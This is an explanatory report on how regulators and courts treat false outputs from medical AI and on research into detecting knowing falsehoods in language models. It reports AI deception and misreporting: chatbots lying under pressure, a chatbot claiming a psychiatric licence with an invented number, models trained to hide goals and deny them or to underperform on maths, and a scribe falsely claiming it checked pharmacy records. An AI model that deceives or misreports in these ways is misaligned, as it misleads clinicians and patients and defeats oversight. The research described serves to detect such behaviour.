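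The government has a harder case when a scribe invents examinations without anyone's instruction, and the vendor may be a better defendant than the clinic. If several clinics had complained about invented examinations and the vendor kept selling the product unchanged, the government could argue that the vendor was knowingly causing false claims. The vendor would probably cite its contract. McGuireWoods reports that many such contracts make the customer solely responsible for compliance, and some require the customer to cover the vendor's losses from billing errors. Those terms do not bind the government, which could use them against the clinic as a written acknowledgement that the clinic knew the software's limits before it sent the first bill.

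## How do medical device regulators treat false outputs?

The civil claims described so far arise after an injury or a false bill. Device regulators can act earlier, by deciding which products companies may sell and on what evidence. In the US, the regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Its rules mostly classify errors by their effect on patients and seldom depend on what anyone knew. They apply only to software that counts as a medical device, which excludes much of the software that might draft "no known drug allergies".

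### When software is a device

Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The FDA can infer that intent from the maker's advertising, the product's design and the way the maker sells it. If two companies sold the same language model and only one promoted it for diagnosis, only that company would therefore be selling a device.

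In 2016 Congress removed some decision support from the definition. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's current guidance on this exemption, which has four conditions:

- The software does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart tracing.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional.
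- It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The FDA published its revised guidance on clinical decision support software on January 6, 2026, and reissued it on January 29 with a minor correction. Marty Makary, then FDA commissioner, presented it as a cut in unnecessary regulation. The law firm Covington, in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), found that the guidance kept many existing policies and was not a fundamental change.

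The FDA has relaxed its treatment of software that gives a single recommendation. Such software normally fails the third condition because it directs the doctor instead of offering options. The FDA no longer intends to enforce the device rules against it if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions hold. In one of the FDA's examples, software recommends a particular antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics, but the example doesn't mention allergies.

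### A scribe, a diagnostic assistant and a chatbot

| Product | Likely position in the US | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| AI scribe that drafts notes | Not a device | Adding its own diagnoses or treatment advice |
| Diagnostic assistant for hospital doctors | Exempt if it works from the written record and shows its basis | Reading scans, raising urgent alarms or hiding its basis |
| General chatbot | Outside FDA oversight in practice | Promotion for diagnosis or treatment |

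An AI scribe's purpose is clerical, and a false line in a note doesn't obviously change that purpose, even if it does as much harm as a wrong diagnosis. The guidance also lists discharge papers and drug-allergy warnings as functions that can qualify for the exemption. If the false line is about a drug allergy, the software that drafted it and the alert that might have caught it could both be outside the device rules.

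The hospital assistant is harder to classify. Software that suggests possible diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values can fall outside the device rules, and it may even suggest a single diagnosis if the alternatives are highly improbable. If the same product also reads the patient's X-ray, it is a device. Software that raises an alarm for sepsis or stroke is also a device, because a doctor in an emergency has little time to review the basis for the alarm. The FDA justifies this partly by citing *automation bias*, people's tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, especially under time pressure.

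The exemption covers only software for professionals. The FDA says that software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device, although it chooses not to enforce the rules against some low-risk products. Yet MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots are currently outside the agency's purview. This is probably because device status depends on intended use, and companies such as OpenAI maintain that a general chatbot is not meant to replace medical care. That position is harder to defend for ChatGPT Health, a feature built for health questions, though a wellness or information service is still not necessarily a device. Patients therefore often get answers from the least regulated products, even though they are the group least able to spot false ones.

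### When the stated basis is false

The fourth condition of the exemption assumes that the basis shown to the doctor is the real one. Suppose a hospital's AI assistant recommends a drug and cites a treatment guideline. If the guideline doesn't exist, a doctor who looks for it will find out. A real guideline that didn't influence the recommendation is a bigger problem, because the doctor can check it and find nothing wrong. The model may have followed a hint in the doctor's question, as models did in the tests by Geduk and colleagues, and then cited the guideline as a justification.

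The vendor can still reasonably argue for keeping the exemption. The statute refers to what the software is *intended* to enable, so a product built to display its sources might qualify even if some of its explanations are wrong. The vendor could add that a doctor who reads the guideline and agrees that it fits the patient has reviewed the recommendation independently, however it was produced. This argument works when the stated reason is sufficient on its own, but less well when the doctor needs to know how the software reached its recommendation, such as why it ranked one of three acceptable drugs first.

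The guidance also recommends that, beyond giving a plausible reason, the software identify its inputs, point out missing or unexpected data, and help the doctor understand how its logic applied to the patient. In one of the FDA's examples, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram loses the exemption partly because doctors can't see which variables influenced its suggestions. An explanation that names the wrong variables is no better, and may be worse because the doctor thinks they know which ones mattered. A vendor whose own tests showed that its explanations often misrepresented how the software reached its suggestions would struggle to claim that it intended them to permit independent review.

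This is a prediction, because none of the FDA's examples involves an invented explanation. Researchers can test whether a model's stated reasons match what drove its output, but the guidance doesn't call for such tests. A cautious vendor would show the doctor the retrieved passage and the patient's data rather than rely on the model's account of its reasoning.

In the allergy case, these recommendations might let a product keep its exemption even after a knowingly false output, while a product that invented a line might lose it. In variant A, the software should have flagged the gap in the record instead of filling it. In variant B, a product that displayed the penicillin allergy next to its false line would have given the doctor the information needed to catch the error. In variant C, the output falsely claimed that the software had checked pharmacy records, so the doctor couldn't review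 the output's true basis.

### What the FDA's advisers and its discussion paper add

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, which gives the agency nonbinding outside advice, held its first meeting in November 2024 on generative AI. The second day focused on monitoring products after they reach the market, according to FDA's *Summary Minutes for Day 2* (2024). The law firm Jones Day concluded from the meeting that products may need additional regulatory controls throughout their life, in *FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee Discusses Total Product Lifecycle Considerations* (2024).

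In November 2025, the committee discussed generative AI devices for mental health. *FDA assesses AI-driven digital mental health devices* (ICT&health, 2025) reports that members warned about people's susceptibility to AI outputs, the difficulty of monitoring suicidal thoughts, and the effects of long-term use. *When the market asks no price* (Niculescu, 2026) adds that the committee identified sycophancy as a specific risk of these devices. In later lawsuits, a manufacturer will find it hard to argue that sycophancy was an unknown danger, because the FDA's own advisers had discussed it.

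FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) reports that the committee's chair, Ami Bhatt, opened by explaining that the meeting would not focus on broadly available AI tools. Those are the tools most people use. William Agnew, an AI ethics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, said at the meeting that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists.

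The FDA's newest document is a discussion paper from August 18, 2026, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. It is not draft guidance and changes no policy. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a detailed account by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, explains that the FDA's paper would place each function on two scales. One measures how independently the function acts, from giving information to acting without supervision. The other measures how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain would rank high even though it is only information, and adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower its rank.

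Before approval, the device would take something like a doctor's exams, followed by checks under realistic conditions. Ten groups of tests would cover areas such as knowledge of drug interactions and resistance to giving too much reassurance. False confidence on contested or outdated information would count as a safety failure, whether the model was guessing or had better information. None of the ten groups, as Innolitics lists them, tests what information the model had. But one covers repeated and reworded questions and another covers emotional manipulation, so a tester could learn a good deal about sycophancy from them by comparing answers to neutral and leading questions.

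After approval, companies would keep testing, and independent clinicians might review samples of real outputs. The FDA is considering whether such monitoring could justify accepting more uncertainty before a product goes on sale. Innolitics, whose clients would benefit, favours this approach because monitoring can catch failures that no earlier study would predict. But a patient could be injured in the first month by a failure the company had not yet found. Monitoring would also have to look for unreported false statements, because a doctor who believes an invented allergy history has no reason to report it.

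The consultation drew a wide range of advice before it closed, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing health care providers asked the FDA to make developers responsible for safety and performance, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. The FDA can place duties on manufacturers, but it doesn't decide malpractice cases, so granting this request would not in itself protect a doctor who signed a false note.

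The agency has little experience with these products so far. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that it had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, none of them enabled by generative AI. But Innolitics says that an UpDoc product cleared in December 2025 uses a language model. The disagreement may be about definitions, since Innolitics also says that the product's conversation is built around a fixed protocol.

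### Malfunctions, recalls and misleading labels

Under part 803 of the FDA's regulations, the manufacturer of a regulated device normally has 30 days to report information that reasonably suggests the device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury if it happened again. A *malfunction* is a failure to meet the device's specifications or otherwise perform as intended, and the specifications include every claim in the labelling.

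If the software in the allergy case were a device, its manufacturer would have to file the same report in variants A, B and C. The doctor's mistaken remark in variant B would not excuse the manufacturer, because the rule covers injuries involving user error. If a pharmacist caught the false line in time to prevent the injury, the manufacturer would probably still have to report the malfunction.

The manufacturer's knowledge matters here only for determining when the reporting period begins, and the test is much simpler than in fraud. A manufacturer becomes aware of a reportable event when any of its employees does, even if no senior manager understood the problem. Hospitals must also report deaths and serious injuries linked to devices, usually within ten working days.

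Reporters choose from standard codes to describe what went wrong. The codes cover software problems and incorrect results, so a reporter could record a false allergy line under either. They were not designed to separate an invented line from one that contradicted the record. A reporter who knows the difference can explain it in the written narrative, but anyone who wanted to count fabricated outputs would have to read the narratives one by one. If a scribe is not a device, its vendor has no duty to report.

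The FDA also classifies recalls by danger, and the most serious class is for products with a reasonable probability of causing death or serious harm. A manufacturer that issues a software update to reduce a risk to health may have to report it as a correction within ten working days. A vendor that repaired its allergy template without reporting the repair could therefore break the rules, even if the repair worked.

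Under the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a device is *misbranded* if its labelling is "false or misleading in any particular", which can include leaving out an important fact. The government can secure a conviction without proving that anyone intended to deceive. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction under the same Act of a supermarket chain's president, who was fined $250 over rats in a food warehouse because he had the authority to prevent the violation. A first offence is normally a misdemeanour with up to a year in prison, but intent to defraud or mislead makes it a felony with up to three years.

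An accuracy rate in a device's instructions is clearly labelling. If the rate is wrong, the device is misbranded, whether the company invented the figure, miscalculated it or knew the true one. It is much less clear whether a sentence the model generates is also labelling. "I have checked the pharmacy record" could count, because it describes the product's own performance and appears on its screen. But Congress wrote the definition of labelling for printed matter that accompanies a product, and a court might well treat the sentence as the device's output instead.

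### Europe and the UK

The EU's Medical Device Regulation also starts from intended purpose, but it has no general exemption for software that lets a doctor review the basis for its recommendations. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally at least class IIa, which requires assessment by an outside body. The class rises with the harm a wrong decision could do, up to class III for death or irreversible deterioration. A hospital AI assistant that needs no authorisation in the US may therefore need a certificate in the EU. A general chatbot can still fall outside the regulation if its maker assigns it no medical purpose.

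The regulation also judges falsehood by its effect. It forbids claims that may mislead users or patients about what a device does or how safe it is, without requiring proof that the manufacturer knew they were false. Manufacturers must report serious incidents, and the definition of an incident includes inadequate information from the manufacturer as well as malfunctions. National law and the new Product Liability Directive cover compensation separately.

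The EU's AI Act classifies AI that is itself a medical device as "high-risk" if the device rules require an outside assessment. Its provider must manage risks, keep records, achieve appropriate accuracy and design the system so that people can oversee it and stay alert to automation bias. Legislators have postponed these duties until August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and until December 2, 2027 for a separate list of high-risk uses that includes triage of emergency patients. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed looser device rules that would take medical devices out of the direct scope of these duties.

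One provision of the EU AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" that distort people's decisions and cause significant harm. A vendor that instructed its model to hide a drug's risks could break this ban. An ordinary false statement about a patient's allergies would be hard to fit under it, even if the model had the right answer, because nobody designed the software to mislead.

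Great Britain still uses device regulations from 2002. Under them, much medical software falls in the lowest class, which manufacturers certify themselves. The regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), plans to move more of it into classes that require outside assessment. The MHRA has set up a national commission on AI in health care, which asked for evidence in late 2025 on new rules and on how companies, health services and clinicians should share responsibility. England is already stricter than the US on scribes. In its 2025 guidance, NHS England treats scribes that summarise consultations with generative AI as likely medical devices and expects suppliers to register them. Registration in the lowest class requires no outside test of how often a scribe fabricates content, but it does bring the product under the incident-reporting rules.

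### Chatbots that claim a licence

States regulate who may practise medicine, and those laws can apply to chatbots that the FDA does not regulate. On May 1, 2026, Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies under the state's Medical Practice Act over the company's Character.AI chatbots. WHYY's *Pennsylvania sues AI company* reports that a state investigator searched the service for "psychiatry" and found many characters, including Emilie, whose description called it a doctor of psychiatry. Emilie had had about 45,500 interactions with users by mid-April. Entrepreneur's *A Chatbot Claimed to Be a Licensed Psychiatrist* adds that the chatbot offered treatment for depression. When the investigator asked whether it was licensed in Pennsylvania, it said yes and gave a made-up licence number.

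That answer may combine both kinds of error. The number was fabricated, and the claim to hold a licence would be knowingly false if the same model, asked neutrally, would answer that it is software and has no licence. The claim could also be role-play, since users create these characters and the service instructs the model to stay in character. The company says its characters are fictional and every chat has a prominent disclaimer.

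The court doesn't have to choose among these explanations to accept Pennsylvania's theory. According to Levy (2026), the state wants an order stopping the chatbots from engaging in the unlawful practice of medicine. Because it isn't seeking compensation for an injured patient, it doesn't need to show that anyone relied on Emilie. The company's best defence is probably that a reasonable user would know the psychiatrist was fictional. This defence is more convincing if the user wrote the character than if they searched for "psychiatry" because they were depressed.

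Since January 2026, California law has prohibited AI systems from using terms or phrases that indicate or imply that a licensed human professional is providing the care or advice. The prohibition covers the system's functions as well as its advertising, and it applies to both developers and businesses that deploy the system. Each prohibited use is a separate violation. The law's text does not require that anyone knew the implication was false.

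The law would cover a chatbot that signed its advice "Dr Emilie", but not one that gave the same dangerous advice while identifying itself as software. ArentFox Schiff reports that Winters has pleaded California's AI licensing rules in his lawsuit against OpenAI over his pulmonary embolism. The embolism happened in July 2025, before the prohibition took effect, so the prohibition may help his request for an order about the product's future more than his claim for damages. The firm also lists new statutes in Delaware and Tennessee that could apply when an AI tool diagnoses patients or recommends treatment.

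### When federal approval blocks a patient's claim

FDA approval can protect a manufacturer from lawsuits. Federal law bars states from imposing safety requirements on a device that are "different from, or in addition to" federal ones, and a jury's finding that a design was defective can count as such a requirement. This is called *preemption*, and how many lawsuits it blocks depends on how the device reached the market.

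In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), a patient sued over a failed pacemaker lead. The lead had gone through the 510(k) process, in which a manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The US Supreme Court let the claims proceed because that review had compared the lead with an older one and had not imposed specific requirements on its design. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a patient sued after a balloon catheter burst during a heart procedure. The catheter had passed premarket approval, the much more demanding review for the riskiest devices, and the Court held that federal law preempted the patient's design and warning claims. The Court noted that the FDA spent an average of about 1,200 hours on each premarket approval review and about 20 on each 510(k) review.

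Most AI devices have come through the 510(k) process, so *Lohr* should leave most patients free to sue. Makers of the few devices with premarket approval would have strong protection against claims that a better design would have prevented a false output. The FDA's willingness to rely more on monitoring after devices reach the market could complicate this, because a manufacturer might seek the protection of approval for a product whose safety the agency had largely left to be assessed later. Some generative AI products are in an FDA pilot that exempts them from premarket authorisation. Their makers have no approval to rely on, and neither do the makers of scribes and chatbots that aren't devices.

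Even if a device has premarket approval, a patient can bring a *parallel claim*, a state claim based on conduct that federal law also forbids, such as departing from the approved design. Courts disagree about whether failing to report malfunctions to the FDA can support a parallel claim. The answer could decide a case in which a manufacturer received dozens of complaints about false allergy entries and reported none of them to the FDA.

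The Supreme Court has held that federal law preempts state-law claims of fraud on the FDA. In *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), patients injured by bone screws alleged that a consultant had obtained clearance by misrepresenting what the screws were for. The Court reasoned that policing such fraud is the agency's job, and that state juries could upset its judgement about when to punish.

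*Buckman* matters most in variant D. Suppose the software was a device and the vendor's 510(k) application omitted the tests that had revealed the fault. A knowing omission could expose the vendor to federal prosecution, but the patient could not win damages by proving that the FDA would have refused clearance had it seen the results. The patient could still claim that the design was defective or that the vendor misled the hospital. The tests would be useful evidence for both claims, but the patient's lawyer would have to present them as proof of what the vendor failed to tell doctors and avoid basing the case on their omission from the application.

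## Can researchers tell whether a model held the truth when it stated a falsehood?

Under most of the rules described so far, an injured patient can win without proving what a model held. Such proof could still help to show that a safer design was feasible, and some researchers now report that they can detect knowing falsehoods with high accuracy. They do not all detect the same thing. Saying that a model "knew" about a penicillin allergy could mean any of the following:

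- *Availability*: the model had the allergy in its input, or could state it correctly when asked in another way.
- *Representation*: the model's internal activity marked the allergy as real while it was writing the false line.
- *Aim*: the model wrote the false line in order to make the doctor believe it.

It is easiest to prove that the truth was available to the model and hardest to prove that the model aimed to mislead. The model may simply have failed to use the information it had, so proving that the truth was available does not prove an attempt to mislead, though it is easy to confuse the two.

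### What it means for a model to believe something

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, define a knowing falsehood as a statement that the model believes is false, and leave intent out of it. On their account, a model believes something if any one of three conditions holds:

1. The context contains clear evidence for it, such as a search result that states it.
2. The model contradicts it under pressure but states it reliably once researchers remove the pressure.
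3. The model has learned its training material so well that it must have absorbed the fact.

Some researchers call a knowing falsehood *contextual* if evidence in the context establishes that the model held the truth. Anyone can identify such a falsehood from the transcript alone. They call all other knowing falsehoods *introspective*, and identifying these takes some knowledge of the particular model. A draft note that contradicts the patient's record looks like a contextual falsehood.

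This is a sensible way to label thousands of examples, since a competent model will usually register a plain statement in its input. It is a weaker basis for judging a single injury, because the model could have missed the entry in question. In Variant B, the context also included the doctor's suggestion that the patient had no allergies, and a vendor could say that this made the evidence unclear. Doctors do sometimes remove a recorded penicillin allergy after testing the patient.

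Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) give a more general definition in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, they hold that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing that belief to it predicts its behaviour. On this view, an investigator could ask the model that drafted the false line to choose an antibiotic for the same patient. If the model consistently avoided penicillin and related drugs, that would be good evidence that it was taking the allergy into account. Some philosophers also require an internal structure that represents the belief. Smith and colleagues think such a structure might be sufficient for belief but is not necessary.

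Some researchers argue that they cannot properly test a deception detector because they lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. They say a model's false statement could be a reflex, like the whining of a dog that has learned that whining at the door gets it into the garden. It could also be role-play, or the prompt could have changed what the model believes, in which case the statement is sincere.

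Hollinsworth and colleagues avoid part of this argument by looking for knowing falsehoods instead of deception. Smith and colleagues had already argued that this approach runs into the same problems. For example, a model trained to give wrong answers whenever a trigger phrase appears may still represent the right answer, or it may have learned that the trigger changes which answer is right.

In one of their examples, a model evidently represented its answer as wrong but was hardly trying to deceive anyone. In an early version of a test by other researchers, the user asked a question about modifying viruses, said that a correct answer would help to build a bioweapon, and demanded a single letter in reply. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan.

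### Asking again without the pressure

The simplest method is to compare a model's answer under pressure with its answer to a neutral question. Chen and colleagues did this in their drug-name experiment. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) turned the comparison into a general test with about 1,500 cases.

Each case contains a factual claim with a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to state something false. The researchers also ask about the same fact three times in neutral prompts, and add two related questions if the claim has a yes-or-no answer. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief, and a contradictory statement under pressure counts as a lie. If the neutral answers conflict, the model has no settled belief and cannot have lied. A second language model reads all the responses and records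 what each one asserts.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models in early 2025, all of them now out of date. Among the ten in their published ranking, the share of cases in which the model lied ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Models trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60). A vendor therefore cannot use its product's score on a medical exam to show that the product does not knowingly state falsehoods.

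Human checkers agreed with the automatic labels in 86% of 150 sampled cases. Ren and colleagues also asked GPT-4o, outside the original role, whether it had just lied, and its answers matched their labels 84% of the time.

One of the test's six categories needs no belief questions because the prompt supplies all the relevant facts, as *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) explains. Of the six, this category is the closest to variant B, where the patient's record was part of the input.

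Smith and colleagues doubt that many of these cases show lying. In one, the model plays a secret service agent whom the president asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered in the style of a novel, describing its own ramrod posture before giving the false assurance. Most of the Google models they tested also rated most categories of these test prompts as much less plausible than prompts from real products. When asked who had probably written the test prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed an AI safety researcher.

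With an AI scribe, whose prompt describes an ordinary clerical job, a change of belief is a bigger worry than role-play. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and found it very difficult to make it abandon that identity. By contrast, a model playing a character from Ren and colleagues' test nearly always dropped the part when told to stop. If a single line in a prompt can change what a model treats as its own name, a doctor's remark may change what it treats as the patient's allergy status. A neutral question asked later can show that the correct status was available to the model, but not what the model represented after reading the remark.

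The neutral answer may not be honest either. Wu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, looked for deception where nobody had applied any pressure. They gave 16 models lists of invented people and their contacts, and asked whether one person could reach another through a chain of contacts. Their measure of *deceptive intention* compares two sets of equally hard questions, one with the correct answer "yes" and the other with the correct answer "no":

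ρ = ln [ P(correct when the answer is "yes") / P(correct when the answer is "no") ]

A model that was right on 90% of the "yes" questions and 45% of the "no" questions would score ln 2, or about 0.69. A model with no lean either way would score zero. Their measure of *deceptive behaviour* uses a hard question and an easier one that depends on the same critical fact:

δ = P(wrong on the hard question and right on the easy one)

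Wu and colleagues use the model's answer to the easy question as a proxy for its belief, assuming that simple questions are more likely to elicit the truth. They also ask each question in reverse and average the results to cancel out any general tendency to answer "yes".

The researchers acknowledge that neither measure is enough alone, because a systematic mistake could produce a high ρ and random guessing on hard questions could produce a high δ. They treat high scores on both as strong evidence of deception, and found that for most models the two rose together as the questions got harder.

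That pattern also has an innocent explanation. Suppose a model cannot follow a long chain and falls back on assuming that the two people are connected. It will do well when the chain is complete and badly when a link is missing, so ρ is high. It will also answer easy questions about the missing link correctly, so δ is high. But it never worked out the answer to the hard question, so it had nothing to conceal. Similarly, a model could answer correctly about one page of a medical record but fall back on a stock phrase when summarising 200 pages.

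### Measuring how far repeated answers scatter

Another approach is to ask the same question many times. A model that is inventing an answer may invent a different one each time, as happened when Kalai and colleagues got three wrong dates for one birthday. The best-known measure is *semantic entropy*, which researchers at Oxford developed. It groups answers by meaning, so that "allergic to penicillin" and "has a penicillin allergy" count as the same answer, and then measures how evenly the answers spread across the groups:

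H = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

Here p(c) is the share of answers in group c, and the sum runs over all the groups. Suppose a model answers a question about a patient's allergies ten times. It reports no allergies in four answers, a penicillin allergy in three, a latex allergy in two and an aspirin allergy in one. The entropy is −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 1.28. It would be zero if all ten answers agreed and about 2.30 if they all differed.

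Researchers usually grade such detectors by *AUROC*, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen bad answer a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that semantic entropy detected wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for a version that ignored meaning.

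The measure can detect a fabrication only if the model's answers vary. A model with no allergy information might write the stock phrase "no known drug allergies" ten times out of ten. The entropy would be zero, and the fabrication in variant A would look like knowledge. A model that agreed with a mistaken doctor every time would also score zero.

High entropy can also mislead. A model that followed the record in half of its answers and the doctor's remark in the other half would have a semantic entropy of 0.69, even though its input always contained the correct information. Semantic entropy measures how consistent a model's answers are in meaning, so an investigator using it for variant B would have to calculate it with and without the doctor's remark. If the model gave ten correct answers without the remark and ten wrong ones with it, that would show that the model was not guessing and that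 the remark had changed its output.

### Training a probe on the model's activations

A *probe* is the only one of these methods that tries to read representation directly. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Researchers collect statements that they have labelled as honest or knowingly false, run the model on them and save the activations. They then fit a simple classifier, usually of the form

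P(knowingly false) = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights, b is a constant and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts w and b until the classifier matches the labels as well as it can. The real test is whether it also works on falsehoods unlike those in its training data.

Hollinsworth and colleagues assembled the largest such training set so far, with 163,016 transcripts in 28 families. In about three-quarters of them, they added a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?" to an existing dataset, with both true and false replies. A few families cover special cases, including assistants that misrepresent their earlier use of tools, as in variant C. The researchers used only falsehoods that can be identified from the context, and estimate that fewer than 1% of the labels are wrong. They also tried more elaborate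 classifiers, including a small neural network that takes the combined activations from many tokens and six layers as input.

To score a response, the researchers add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and run the probe twice, once with the reply "Yes" and once with "No". They then subtract one score from the other, which cancels out features of the conversation that would raise or lower both scores equally.

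In their tests on software agents with a hidden side task, the best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987, slightly above the 0.977 of the strongest monitor that read only the agents' visible actions. The tests on introspective falsehoods are closer to the problem of a false clinical note. In one test, the researchers kept only exam questions that a model had answered the same way all ten times, then added a hint that pushed it towards another answer. On all but the smallest models in one family, the elaborate probe detected almost perfectly whether the final answer matched the earlier one. In another test, two models gave the same denial of a hidden goal, but only one denial was true. The probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995.

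These are the best results any probe has achieved on this problem, but they varied between models. Eight of the tests used models trained to hold a hidden goal and deny it. The probes scored between 0.90 and 0.997 on five of these, 0.81 and 0.83 on two models that concealed a belief about the user's gender, and only 0.63 on one that deliberately failed maths questions. Hollinsworth and colleagues present evidence that this last model did not believe it had the goal. They may be right, but the result shows how hard it is to tell whether a probe failed or the model never held the belief.

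A much simpler method did about as well on the same eight models. It involves asking the model whether the response was truthful and comparing the probabilities it assigns to "Yes" and "No". The median AUROC was 0.913 for this method and 0.908 for the elaborate probe.

A probe's results can also depend on context. The researchers trained one model to steer business customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so. For these customers, the probe caught 94% of the false denials while wrongly flagging 2% of honest answers. When the prompt described the user as a free customer, the probe flagged only 2% of the same denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model's free-tier persona might not "believe" that it had the goal. An expert who tested a medical model outside its original setting could therefore get a clear result that doesn't show what the model believed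 when it made the statement.

Other results are less encouraging. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained the models used in seven of those eight tests and tried their own detectors. They measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. On models that had followed a prompt to lie, detectors based on activations or word probabilities had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85. On models trained to conceal something, the median scores fell to between 0.50 and 0.65, where 0.50 is no better than guessing. Hollinsworth and colleagues' larger dataset and better classifiers may explain much of their improvement. The measures also differ, since AUROC, unlike balanced accuracy, doesn't require choosing a threshold.

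The choice of threshold can change a headline result. Cooney and colleagues re-examined a well-known 2025 probe that its developers said caught at least 96% of lies with 1% false alarms. After they corrected an error in how the released code set the threshold, the detection rate was 73%.

A harder problem for medicine is that nobody instructs an AI scribe to lie. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports overall AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.98 for a detector on two Llama models, but most of the deceptive responses in the test came from models instructed to deceive. On the few hundred that arose without such an instruction, the AUROCs fell to between 0.53 and 0.72. *Rift* (2026) is more encouraging, since its probe, trained on a Qwen model, also detected lies in two other model families and worked across languages. But its prompts asked for those lies, so it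 does not show whether the probe would detect uninstructed ones.

A probe may also learn how lies are worded rather than what the model believes. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, tested this with models that answered "I do not know the answer." On Llama-3.3-70B, 78 of these replies were false, because the model had shown elsewhere that it knew the answer, and 112 were honest. Detectors built from honest and deceptive role-play mostly responded to the words of the denial and could not distinguish the false replies from the honest ones on that model.

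Al Zami and colleagues then built a detector based on what the model knew. They asked questions that it could answer and questions that nobody could, inserted the same denial after each, and took the average difference in activations between the two sets. The detector separated false denials from identical honest ones on two of four models, narrowly on a third and not on the fourth. In wider tests, they set thresholds that flagged 1% of honest answers, and none of six detectors caught half of the lies on any model. These detectors were simpler than the best of Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes, but the results are a reason for caution about AUROC, because a detector can score highly even when few lies stand out clearly enough to identify with confidence.

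False alarms would make routine screening with a probe impractical. In the earlier example, a scribe contradicts a listed allergy in 100 of a million notes. A probe that caught 94 of those notes with a 2% false alarm rate would also flag about 20,000 harmless ones, while the automatic check against the allergy list would flag 4,900 harmless ones.

An investigator looking into one injury already knows that the line is false and wants to know whether the model held the truth or made an innocent mistake. Most of these tests instead compare knowing falsehoods with honest statements. A probe could pass them by detecting something that inventions and lies share, such as a lack of support in the text, and still fail to distinguish variant A from variant B.

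### The hypocrisy gap

Shiromani, Chaudhury and Kunda (2026), in *The Hypocrisy Gap*, applied this kind of method to sycophancy. They first translated activations into a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once, using a tool called a sparse autoencoder. They then trained a probe to tell true claims from false ones when the model received a neutral question such as "Is this claim factually correct?" This gives two scores for each test question:

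- T, the truth score when the model considers the correct answer neutrally.
- F, the average truth score of its explanation after a user has confidently suggested a wrong answer.

The gap is H = T − F, with both scores on a common scale. A large gap is supposed to mean that the model recognised the truth in the neutral setting and then argued against it.

On three small models, H detected sycophantic answers with AUROCs of 0.55 to 0.73. When Shiromani and colleagues counted only cases where the probe indicated that the model knew the right answer, the range was 0.55 to 0.74, and for two of the models the margin of error included 0.5, the score expected from guessing. Adapting the autoencoder to the sycophancy data raised the scores to 0.96 and 0.94 on two other models. The researchers caution that these adapted versions are specialised and may not work on other kinds of deception.

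The published figures also raise doubts about what H measures. On Gemma-2B, a low explanation score (F) alone identifies sycophancy with an AUROC of about 0.76, compared with 0.73 for the full gap. F alone also does better on the Llama model. Most of the detection therefore came from the explanation's score, and adding the supposed belief score (T) made it slightly worse. An explanation that defends a wrong answer contains false claims, so its activations may look false whether or not the model ever recognised the truth. Shiromani and colleagues describe "internal belief" as a convenient shorthand. T also comes from a separate neutral prompt, so it is evidence that the truth was available to the model, not that the model represented it while answering the user.

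### Reading the model's written reasoning

Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning sometimes settles whether the model held the truth. Cooney and colleagues trained models to conceal a belief about the user's gender. One model wrote in its reasoning that it knew the user was female and should deny knowing, then told the user that it had no information about their gender. In a clinical equivalent, the model's reasoning would include the penicillin allergy, the doctor's apparent certainty that there was none, and a decision to leave the allergy out. That would be strong evidence of representation and, depending on the reason given, perhaps of aim.

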